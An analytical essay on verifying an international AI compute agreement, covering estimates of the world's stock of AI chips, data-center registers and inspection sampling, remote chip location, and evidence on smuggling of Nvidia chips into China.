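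An error of 5% in the total would be about a million H100e, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. Leaving failures aside, if inspectors locate 19.2 million H100e, either the estimate of 20.2 million is correct and a million are missing, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, or the estimate is 5% too high and nothing is missing. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. If the true total is 21.2 million and inspectors locate 20.2 million, their count will match the estimate while a million H100e remain hidden.

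An estimate of the world total would have to be accurate to about 0.5% to reveal a missing cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents if the total were about 20 million, and to 0.2% if it were 50 million. No estimate based on revenue and average prices will come close to that accuracy. The method can still expose a large omission, such as a state declaring only half of what its companies bought, and inspectors can use it to decide which companies to question first.

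### What the chipmakers' own records would add

Much of the error comes from estimating without access to the companies' records. Outsiders may have to divide Nvidia's revenue by a guessed price, but Nvidia can look up its shipments. The 2025 draft agreement led by Scher proposes that governments subpoena sales records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Onni Aarne and James Petrie, 2025) proposes a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records.

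A census would replace estimates of price and product mix with a count of each model. If the records included serial numbers, inspectors could also check individual chips in a server hall against them. This would make the comparison much more sensitive, because inspectors could identify which chips were missing and who bought them, rather than only that a million H100e were missing from the total.

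However, the chipmaker's list often shows the company that assembled or sold the server, not the one that owns it. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in only about 20% of its data-center revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. Governments would have to subpoena those companies too and match their records to Nvidia's. Each resale adds another set of records, and small resellers may keep poor records or go out of business.

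Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could make firms falsify their records. To hide computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, the United States would need Nvidia to erase about 40,000 Blackwell chips from its records. At $37,000 each, those chips represent $1.5 billion in sales, or 1.3% of the compute revenue Nvidia reported for the nine months to October 2025. An outsider reading Nvidia's accounts could easily miss a change of that size.

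Other companies' records would make the fraud harder. TSMC would still have a record of the dies it made, and the memory makers of the stacks they delivered. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a simple check that calculates how many components the estimated chip sales would have required and compares the result with estimates of supply. An inspectorate could do the same with the suppliers' actual records. The United States would then need help from companies in Taiwan and probably South Korea to hide 40,000 Blackwells. Chinese officials might not find this fully reassuring, since both places depend on American protection.

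The check is weaker for China. As Huawei moves to dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, its whole supply chain comes under one government, which could order all three companies to alter their records to match. Foreign records would still cover the dies TSMC made and the memory Samsung and others delivered, so inspectors could count Huawei's older chips more confidently than its newer ones.

Records made before any negotiation deserve the most trust, because companies kept them to bill customers and satisfy auditors. Investors worldwide also have copies of the published accounts. A government that wanted to hide chips bought in 2024 would have to change figures that its rivals may already hold.

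### Whether governments could get within 5%

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies in the United States and China could probably estimate how many chips the other country has to within 5% without much difficulty. Greenblatt doesn't expect either side to start actively concealing chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records would exist for most of them. Governments could do better than 5% by preparing in advance, and better still if each tried to prove its holdings to the other during negotiations. Greenblatt considers 5% good enough for a minimal agreement, though the accuracy an agreement needs depends on how many chips it would destroy.

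A commenter replying to Greenblatt notes that public estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50% between Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work. The commenter doubts that American or Chinese intelligence services will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China could reasonably distrust production records that American chipmakers created and shared, the commenter adds, and the United States could likewise distrust Chinese records. The commenter also expects time pressure to make the problem especially hard.

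The disagreement about Huawei matters more for estimates of China's holdings than for estimates of the world total. Epoch AI's January data put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 accelerators, or about 530,000 H100e. If the true figure were 50% higher, the additional 260,000 or so H100e would raise the world total by 1.3%, but would equal nearly a quarter of the 1.12 million attributed to China. An estimate of the world total could therefore be within 5% while the estimate of China's holdings was much further off. Greenblatt's claim concerns each country's holdings, so the reply counts against it.

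Epoch AI's databases also show how uncertain the Chinese figure is. In the ownership data, Chinese customers have just over 5% of the world's computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. The lower estimate measures ownership and leaves out smuggled chips, while the higher one measures location. But an inspector who started from the customs estimate would expect to find about twice as much computing power as one who started from the ownership data.

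A 5% margin of error seems realistic for American holdings. Most of the chips belong to a few large companies that publish accounts, and Epoch AI came within about 7% of Nvidia's own figures without private records. The same accuracy seems unlikely for Chinese holdings unless China gives access to Huawei's accounts and someone establishes how many chips have been smuggled. Intelligence agencies may have sources that researchers lack, such as intercepted messages or informants in factories, but the public evidence doesn't show how much these improve the count.

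### What a halt would change

Every estimate of the world total goes out of date as the stock grows. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That period includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. Since 2024, quarterly sales have doubled about every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

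At that speed, even a short delay causes a large error. On 8 January 2026 Epoch AI published a total of just over 15 million H100e (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). By Epoch AI's later figures, companies had sold about 20 million by then, so the published total was about a quarter too low, mainly because Nvidia's latest accounts ended in October. This error is larger than the 7% gap between the model and Nvidia's own figures.

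A halt would remove the delay. Within a few months of the last sale, chip companies would have reported all their revenue, buyers would have installed most of what they had ordered, and the total would no longer change while analysts estimated it. Analysts could then re-examine old discrepancies. Epoch AI's model produced an estimate 15% below Nvidia's figure for Blackwells, and Epoch AI left the difference partly unexplained because it had newer chips to model and the results were close enough for its purposes. After a halt, there would be no newer chips to model, and an inspectorate would have more reason to explain the difference.

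Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October, and Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were constant within each period. If production stopped mid-quarter, that assumption could put many chips on the wrong side of the halt date, so inspectors would need shipment dates from the companies.

A production halt would not correct errors in estimates of chips already sold. If Epoch AI has misjudged the price of an H100 in 2023, for example, that error would remain after factories stopped in 2027. Only better records can correct it, and inspectors can ask for those whether or not production has stopped.

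Suppose again that the estimate of a stock of 20 million H100e is wrong by 5%, or 1 million. If production halts, the error stays at 1 million until someone finds better evidence. If the stock instead grows 2.6-fold a year untracked and the percentage error stays the same, the error reaches 2.6 million after one year and 6.8 million after two. If inspectors record each new chip as it leaves the factory, the error about the older stock stays at 1 million, as after a halt. Unlike after a halt, however, analysts would have to keep up with new chips while they investigated the old ones.

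The old records may also become less complete and harder to interpret over time, because resellers close, companies discard invoices, and the staff who could explain a strange entry leave. A halt would speed up this decline if it put chip sellers and server assemblers out of business, and a war over Taiwan could cut inspectors off from TSMC's records. An inspectorate should therefore copy the sales and production records as soon as states allow it, whether or not the factories are still running.

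## Declaring and inspecting the known data centers

Sales records can identify the company that bought a chip, but to count the chip, inspectors also need the address of the building that houses it and permission to enter.

### Owners and addresses

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their share was 63% in early 2024, so ownership became more concentrated as total capacity grew. A halt in chip production would stop that trend. But capacity outside the five companies also more than doubled, because the world total more than tripled.

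A large cloud company runs many data centers, and its accelerators can be in buildings that look ordinary. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

The best public evidence about buildings is Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46% of the world's capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it had 86 sites and covered 44%. Koopmanschap and Barten give 15%, but that figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e delivered by then. Working mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements, Epoch AI nearly tripled its coverage in 13 months,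 which suggests that much of the gap in 2025 existed because few people had looked.

The five largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* together have about 4.9 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the total expected for the end of 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis alone has about 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's central estimate, though, is that more than half of the world's capacity is still missing from the map. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 on it and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI also finds data centers below 100 megawatts (MW) harder to discover, yet a site just under that size could hold about 100,000 H100e if it matched the density of the five largest sites, which is about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment. That is the larger of the cluster sizes that Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

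Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the sites on the map rather than counting their chips. It often works out a site's power from its cooling equipment, then infers the chip model from what the owner was buying at the time. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An operator with a million H100e could declare 750,000 without clearly contradicting an estimate with that margin of error.

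There is therefore good evidence that chips are concentrated among a few owners, but the public evidence that they are concentrated in a few buildings comes mainly from the United States. Declarations would supply most of the missing data center addresses, and inspectors would then have to check them.

### The register and the first visit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each state 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, the model and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

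Authorities would begin with the largest clusters. They would start monitoring those above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centers immediately to stop anyone from removing chips before the count. Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters, between 16 and 100 H100e, to take two years, but their treaty text requires states to register them all within 120 days. A state acting in good faith could therefore miss the deadline.

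Suppose a company declares a site with 100,000 accelerators. Baker describes how inspectors could check it, using steps adapted from nuclear inspections. They would compare the building with its declared plans to look for omitted rooms. They would count the chips in the server halls and check the areas that supposedly contain none. Other inspectors would watch the exits so that staff could not move chips out of a room before it was inspected.

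Inspectors should pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, which can reveal that some are missing. They should also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register, which can reveal chips the operator never listed. Because an operator could fill racks with dummy servers that carry the right labels, inspectors should have each selected chip report its identity and run a short test calculation.

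### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine all 100,000 chips individually. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips in the register are missing and inspectors choose *n* entries at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that all *n* are present is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

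*1 − (1 − f)^n*

With 299 checks and 1% of the chips missing, this gives 1 − 0.99^299, or 95%. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding other shortfalls.

| Share of listed chips missing | Chips missing at a site of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect a shortfall depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. This makes large sites relatively easy to inspect, but even a small share missing from one can matter. At a site with a million chips, a 1% shortfall is 10,000 chips, which may be enough to train a frontier model. Inspectors should therefore decide how many missing chips would matter and calculate the percentage to test for from that number.

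The same calculation works worldwide. If the parties declare 20 million chips and 10,000 are missing, inspectors need about 5,990 random checks across all the registers for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. Baker applies a version of the formula to a stock of 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would need about 58,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of 100,000 chips, and about 580,000 for the same chance of detecting a diversion of 10,000. Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors already examine around 140,000 items a year, in addition to checking seals. The number of checks is therefore unlikely to limit the inspectorate.

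The formula assumes that each check is an independent random choice, which would not be true if inspectors checked chips rack by rack. Nvidia sells racks of 72 Blackwell chips, so an inspector could reach 299 chips by opening only five racks. But if the operator had removed 1% of its racks whole, five randomly chosen racks would have only a 5% chance of including a missing one. Inspectors therefore have to draw serial numbers from the entire register and check those chips wherever they are. The operator also has to submit the register before the draw, so that it cannot remove the entries for missing chips.

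Honest mistakes make the result harder to interpret. If technicians forget to record some replacements and 0.5% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of turning up at least one discrepancy even if the operator has hidden nothing. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, such as a failed chip in the sealed store. If the operator had no explanation, the inspectors could count every chip in that hall.

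Even checking every chip at the registered data centers would not reveal an unregistered one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates accounting for known data centers from ruling out hidden ones.

### Between visits

An operator could start moving chips as soon as the inspectors leave. Nuclear inspectors guard against a similar problem with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or a door. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Data center staff often need to replace parts, so they would soon have to break a seal on a whole server hall. Seals on individual racks would work better, with a log entry for each repair. Cameras could cover the doors and loading docks.

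States might also want to station inspectors at the gates of the most important sites. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe a precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Thirty inspectors on duty all year come to almost 11,000 inspector-days, so an inspectorate could do this at only a few sites.

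Operators will have legitimate reasons to move some chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must give 14 days' notice of any transfer, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. Otherwise an operator could answer any request to see a chip by saying it had just left.

Surprise visits are useful only if inspectors arrive before the operator can hide violations. States that have signed the Additional Protocol, which strengthens nuclear inspection agreements, must in some cases admit inspectors to declared facilities on two hours' notice, compared with 24 hours under the older rules. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A crew could empty many racks in that time, so the cameras would have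 to keep working between visits.

Politics can also prevent a surprise visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have not historically used their right to demand special inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger visits automatically. This would improve on the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves such inspections and needs consensus for its proactive decisions. Read literally, those rules might let either country block a visit to its own sites.

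### How small a site to include

Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100e, a threshold based on the training runs they want to prevent. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run would need approval, and about two years to reach 10^24, at which it would become illegal. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own one.

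This threshold is low for an organization that uses AI seriously. A rack of 72 Blackwells, at about 180 H100e, would exceed it, and so would three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Many universities, hospitals and small companies would have to register.

A higher threshold would be much easier to administer, but developers may be able to train one model across several sites that each fall below it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and that a state trying to cheat would probably spread its work out this way. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues cautiously assume that such training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that inspections have to cover small data centers too. Better training methods would also make a fixed threshold less effective over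 time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 H100e could do in two years what takes 144 today, which is one reason their draft also restricts research.

How much work a low threshold would add depends on how many small clusters exist, and nobody has published a reliable count. For a rough estimate, suppose the world has 50 million H100e, with 46% of them in the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map. Suppose another 5%, or 2.5 million, are in clusters of between 16 and 10,000 H100e, averaging 100. That makes 25,000 small clusters. If the remaining 24.5 million are in unmapped sites averaging 50,000 H100e, there are 490 of those, or about 600 large sites in total.

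Four inspectors could visit each large site for two days every quarter, or 32 inspector-days a year. Two inspectors could visit each small cluster for one day a year.

| Rule | Sites | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register sites above 10,000 H100e | 600 | 2,400 | 19,200 |
| Register clusters above 16 H100e and leave them in place | 25,600 | 27,400 | 69,200 |
| Register clusters above 16 H100e and gather the small ones into sites of 10,000 | 850 | 3,400 | 27,200 |

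Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. This figure should be compared with an AI inspectorate's visits rather than its inspector-days. The AI inspectorate would make slightly fewer visits than the IAEA with the higher threshold, and about nine times as many with the lower threshold and the chips left in place.

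The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the unmapped large sites averaged 20,000 H100e, there would be about 1,300 large sites and 5,300 visits a year. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, so some visits would take longer than two days. The workload would also increase if the United States and China each insisted on sending its own team. Even so, inspecting the large sites seems manageable for an organization of roughly the IAEA's size. This agrees with Baker's estimate that data center inspections would cost less than nuclear ones, or at most several times as much.

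The last row of the table shows why Scher and colleagues want to consolidate small clusters. Large data centers could stay where they are, with added monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into shared, monitored buildings. Their owners would keep the chips but use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Moving 25,000 clusters into 250 buildings would cut the number of visits they need from 25,000 a year to 1,000.

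Consolidation might require states to build more data centers first, and it would be a problem for owners who keep their chips on site because they do not want sensitive data to leave. It would also mean moving thousands of loads of chips by road in the first months of an agreement, when inspectors are least experienced and records least complete. Chips could disappear on the way, so inspectors would have to check each load before departure and again on arrival.

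### Military sites, trade secrets and rented halls

Military data centers may be the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work. This creates what they call a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make it less secure. A government could refuse to admit inspectors, or even to disclose that a site exists.

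Past arms control gives some reason to hope that countries would declare their military data centers. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Scher and colleagues cite a classified agreement on coordinates and site diagrams that accompanied the START I treaty of 1991. Counting chips would also reveal less than inspecting what they are doing. The operator could shut down a hall and cover its screens and any unrelated equipment. Inspectors could then count the chips and read their serial numbers without seeing code or data, though they would still learn how much computing power the military had and where to attack it. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites when possible, which would let inspectors count more of it without entering a base.

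Exempting military sites could leave many chips uncounted. A single exempt site could hold 100,000 H100e, far too few to show up in an estimate based on sales. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which deals with registering and consolidating chips, makes no exception for the military. Governments would probably ask for one, and if they got it, they would have to trust each other's statements about what the exempt sites held.

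Companies have similar worries about trade secrets. A register of chip models and connections would show competitors how a company builds its clusters, and transfer notices would reveal its expansion plans. A state could submit national totals openly, keep the detailed list itself, and give inspectors a short code calculated from the list. The code would no longer match if anyone changed an entry, so the state could later reveal only the entries that inspectors had drawn for checking. Inspectors would still enter the building, but Baker notes that states accepted this in the nuclear case.

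Secrets could also leak when inspectors leave for other jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hardware technicians could do most of the chip counting, which doesn't require engineers of that kind. But a technician who had seen inside every major data center would be attractive to any of the companies, so the inspectorate would need rules about which jobs its staff could take after leaving.

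When data center space or hardware is rented, it can be unclear who has to answer the inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and the cloud company may in turn rent the building. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe can let inspectors into the building, but Oracle has the purchase records, and OpenAI may control the software that an inspector would need to interrupt for a test.

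When chip owners rent space in someone else's building, a state could require separate reports from the building operators and the chip owners. The operators would list their tenants and the power each one uses, and the owners would list their chips and the buildings that house them. Comparing the reports would reveal, for example, a tenant with 20 MW of equipment and no chips in the register. This check fails when one company owns both the building and the chips, as the largest cloud companies often do.

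### Can chips report where they are?

Visits would be less important if chips could be located remotely. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a method in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down, though usually not to a particular building.

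The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart identify this key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could move the chip elsewhere and leave a small computer at the declared site to answer in its place. A state has the money and laboratories to attempt the extraction, and it can examine as many chips as it likes.

Avellar judges the method cheap and feasible within about a year, because some chips can already prove their identity. Avellar is writing about export controls, where a method can be useful just by making evasion more expensive. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about agreements between states, because current chips lack location-tracking firmware, owners could decline to install it, and the chips' security would probably not withstand a determined government. They rate this kind of tracking as somewhat useful for clusters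 of around 100 H100e or fewer and give it no role in larger ones. Limiting it to small clusters is sensible, since they are the most expensive to visit and their owners are the least able to extract keys.

Avellar adds that the method offers little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. A chip without power cannot reply, and inspectors cannot tell whether an unresponsive chip is broken, switched off or gone. Unregistered chips would never receive a message. Location reports could therefore alert inspectors to a change at a declared site, but someone would still have to visit to find out what had happened.

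Future chips may be more secure, but Scher and colleagues think that hardware secure enough to make consolidation unnecessary would take another two to five years to develop, and longer to reach data centers. A production halt would stop such chips from replacing the old ones. The alternative would be to fit existing chips with extra security devices, but inspectors would have to find the chips first. Scher and colleagues think adding the devices might take one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

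### Inspections after a halt

A halt would help most with keeping the register up to date. If the world's capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would increase by about 27% in 90 days, so the register would be missing about a fifth of the capacity by the time a state's next update was due. After a halt, the register would stay nearly accurate, apart from repairs, failures and transfers that inspectors already knew about.

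Inspectors would also have fewer deliveries to check. A site that added 100,000 Blackwells in a year would receive about 1,400 racks, and inspectors would have to match each one with the factory's records. At a frozen site, the only accelerators arriving would be repaired ones and transfers announced in advance. Any other delivery that guards or cameras detected would be suspicious.

A halt would substantially reduce the number of inspectors needed. Suppose a first visit takes four inspectors ten days, and the number of large sites grows in a year from 600 to 900. First visits to the 300 new sites would take 12,000 inspector-days, on top of the 19,200 for routine visits to the existing sites. A halt would avoid most of the first visits, once operators had installed the chips they had already bought. If growth continued but was tracked, an inspectorate could do the extra work by hiring more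 people.

Stopping production would do much less to get inspectors into data centers. A defense ministry that had refused them entry before the halt would still have the same secrets to protect, and companies would still want to hide their cluster designs from competitors. Inspectors would also still have to visit or move every small cluster that existed when production stopped, even if there were 25,000 of them.

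## Accounting for smuggled and resold chips

Inspectors who check a server hall in Malaysia against the chipmaker's sales records may find thousands of chips missing. Someone may have sent them on to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some Chinese buyers now get them from middlemen who order through companies in other countries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's capacity and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

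### In the world total but in the wrong country

Smuggled chips are already in the world total as Nvidia sales, so the error they cause is in the national figures.

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 100,000 chips and secretly sends 40,000 of them to China. These numbers are invented. The table shows how the result depends on what each country declares.

| What the countries do | Malaysia declares | China declares | Compared with 100,000 sold |
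|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare what they have | 60,000 | 40,000 | Matches |
| Malaysia declares what it has, China omits the smuggled chips | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 missing |
| Malaysia copies its purchase records, China omits the smuggled chips | 100,000 | 0 | Matches |
| Malaysia copies its purchase records, China declares the smuggled chips | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 too many |

The most dangerous case is when Malaysia copies its purchase records and China omits the chips. The total then matches the sales figures exactly, even though 40,000 chips are hidden. Physical inspections in Malaysia would reveal the shortfall but not that the chips were in China, so inspectors might waste months searching Malaysian warehouses.

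National figures can therefore be very uncertain even when the world total is not. Adding the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval to the 1.12 million H100e already attributed to Chinese owners gives China between 1.4 and 2.7 million. This uncertainty would be a much bigger problem for an agreement that set a limit for each country than for one that relied only on the world total.

### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

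A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated smuggling once from evidence about diversion and once from evidence about resale, then combined the two estimates.

For diversion, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one such attempt, an alleged order for 750 servers that a company's compliance checks stopped. The remaining allegations total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine tenths of that capacity. The other ten range from one involving a student with six chips to one involving about 10,000 chips.

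Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It also divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and reporters have detected, which it puts at about 25% in its central estimate. Nobody has measured this share for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than many others, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals.

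The result depends heavily on that detection rate. Epoch AI's median estimate from diversion is 530,000 H100e, which implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China. The table keeps the 130,000 H100e fixed and changes only the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 24.5% | 530,000 H100e |
| 60% | 217,000 H100e |
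| 80% | 163,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's study gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10–80% in the text but 10–60% in a note. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate. Inspectors have more reason to worry about the high end, which comes from the 10% detection rate given in both places.

The detected share may rise with time. A defense lawyer whom Gerut interviewed expects cases now under investigation to take several years to reach court. Since Epoch AI published its estimate, prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, these would hold about 7,300 chips.

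### Evidence from the resale market

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters have found these sellers fairly easily, because selling export-controlled chips is legal within China and sellers need to attract customers. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

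Seventy sellers averaging 2,000 chips a year would sell 140,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total to about 171,000 a year. The uncertainty is large because Epoch AI's range for a single seller is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Its median estimate from this method is 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

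The diversion and resale estimates are close, but they share some evidence, since five cases appear in both lists. Epoch AI also averaged the two sets of simulations, which made the combined interval narrower than either original. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent.

Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its work to 2025. These are the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

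| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 chips (103,000 H100e) | none |
| ChinaTalk | none | 216,000 chips (312,000 H100e) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips (159,000 H100e) | 280,000 chips (480,000 H100e) |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24–30% higher than CNAS's and ChinaTalk's, but its capacity estimates are about 54% higher because it assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its resale method on CNAS's.

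As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces for its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for individual cards about 400. This implied around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, and several sellers may list the same chips.

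### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The US Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming they were for its own use, and that brokers sent large numbers of them to China.

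The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they give no specific figure for any other period. By Epoch AI's conversion, the $2.5 billion of purchases represents about 141,000 H100e and the $510 million about 29,000. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the purchased servers were diverted. Even after a detailed criminal investigation, then, estimates of the number of chips diverted still range widely.

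The case also shows how a site visit can confirm a false record. According to the US Department of Justice, the defendants placed thousands of dummy servers in the buyer's storage sites after sending the real ones to China. In August 2025, Supermicro's own auditors inspected a warehouse that held some of the dummies. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection.

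An auditor who only counted boxes and copied serial numbers could have reported that everything was present. A dummy server would fail the test calculation that inspectors run in server halls, so they should test stored servers too, even though that means unpacking them and connecting them to power. Prosecutors also have camera footage of people preparing the dummies, so inspectors should have the right to review recordings from before their visit.

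One of the original defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. A co-founder of Supermicro has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and a former sales manager is a fugitive. On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, also a fugitive, to the case. They have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

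### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or about 111,000 H100 equivalents, unaccounted for.

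Some of the 50,000 chips that separate the two figures could have been in storage or in transit, or could have arrived after Nvidia made its list, so the gap doesn't show that anyone smuggled all of them. Epoch AI allowed for anything between zero and 50,000 reaching China. An inspectorate would face the same question at every site where purchases exceeded the count, so it should ask for shipping records and stock lists from the same date.

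Inspectors would need import records as well as sellers' accounts, because a company can keep importing chips after the seller says it has cut that company off. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). That would be about 23,000 GPUs at the average value of Megaspeed's earlier imports.

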